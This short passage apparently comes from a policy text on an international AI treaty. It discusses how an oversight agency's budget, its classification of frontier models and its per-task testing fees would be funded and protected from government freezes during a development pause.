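During the pause, the agency assesses fewer models but inspects more data centres, so its budget hardly changes. Someone outside the agency would have to check that officials did not classify too many models as frontier. The payments per task would also have to rise as testing became more expensive. If the governments that host the developers had to approve every increase, they could freeze the budget again. The treaty could instead let an independent panel propose new amounts, which would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voted against them.
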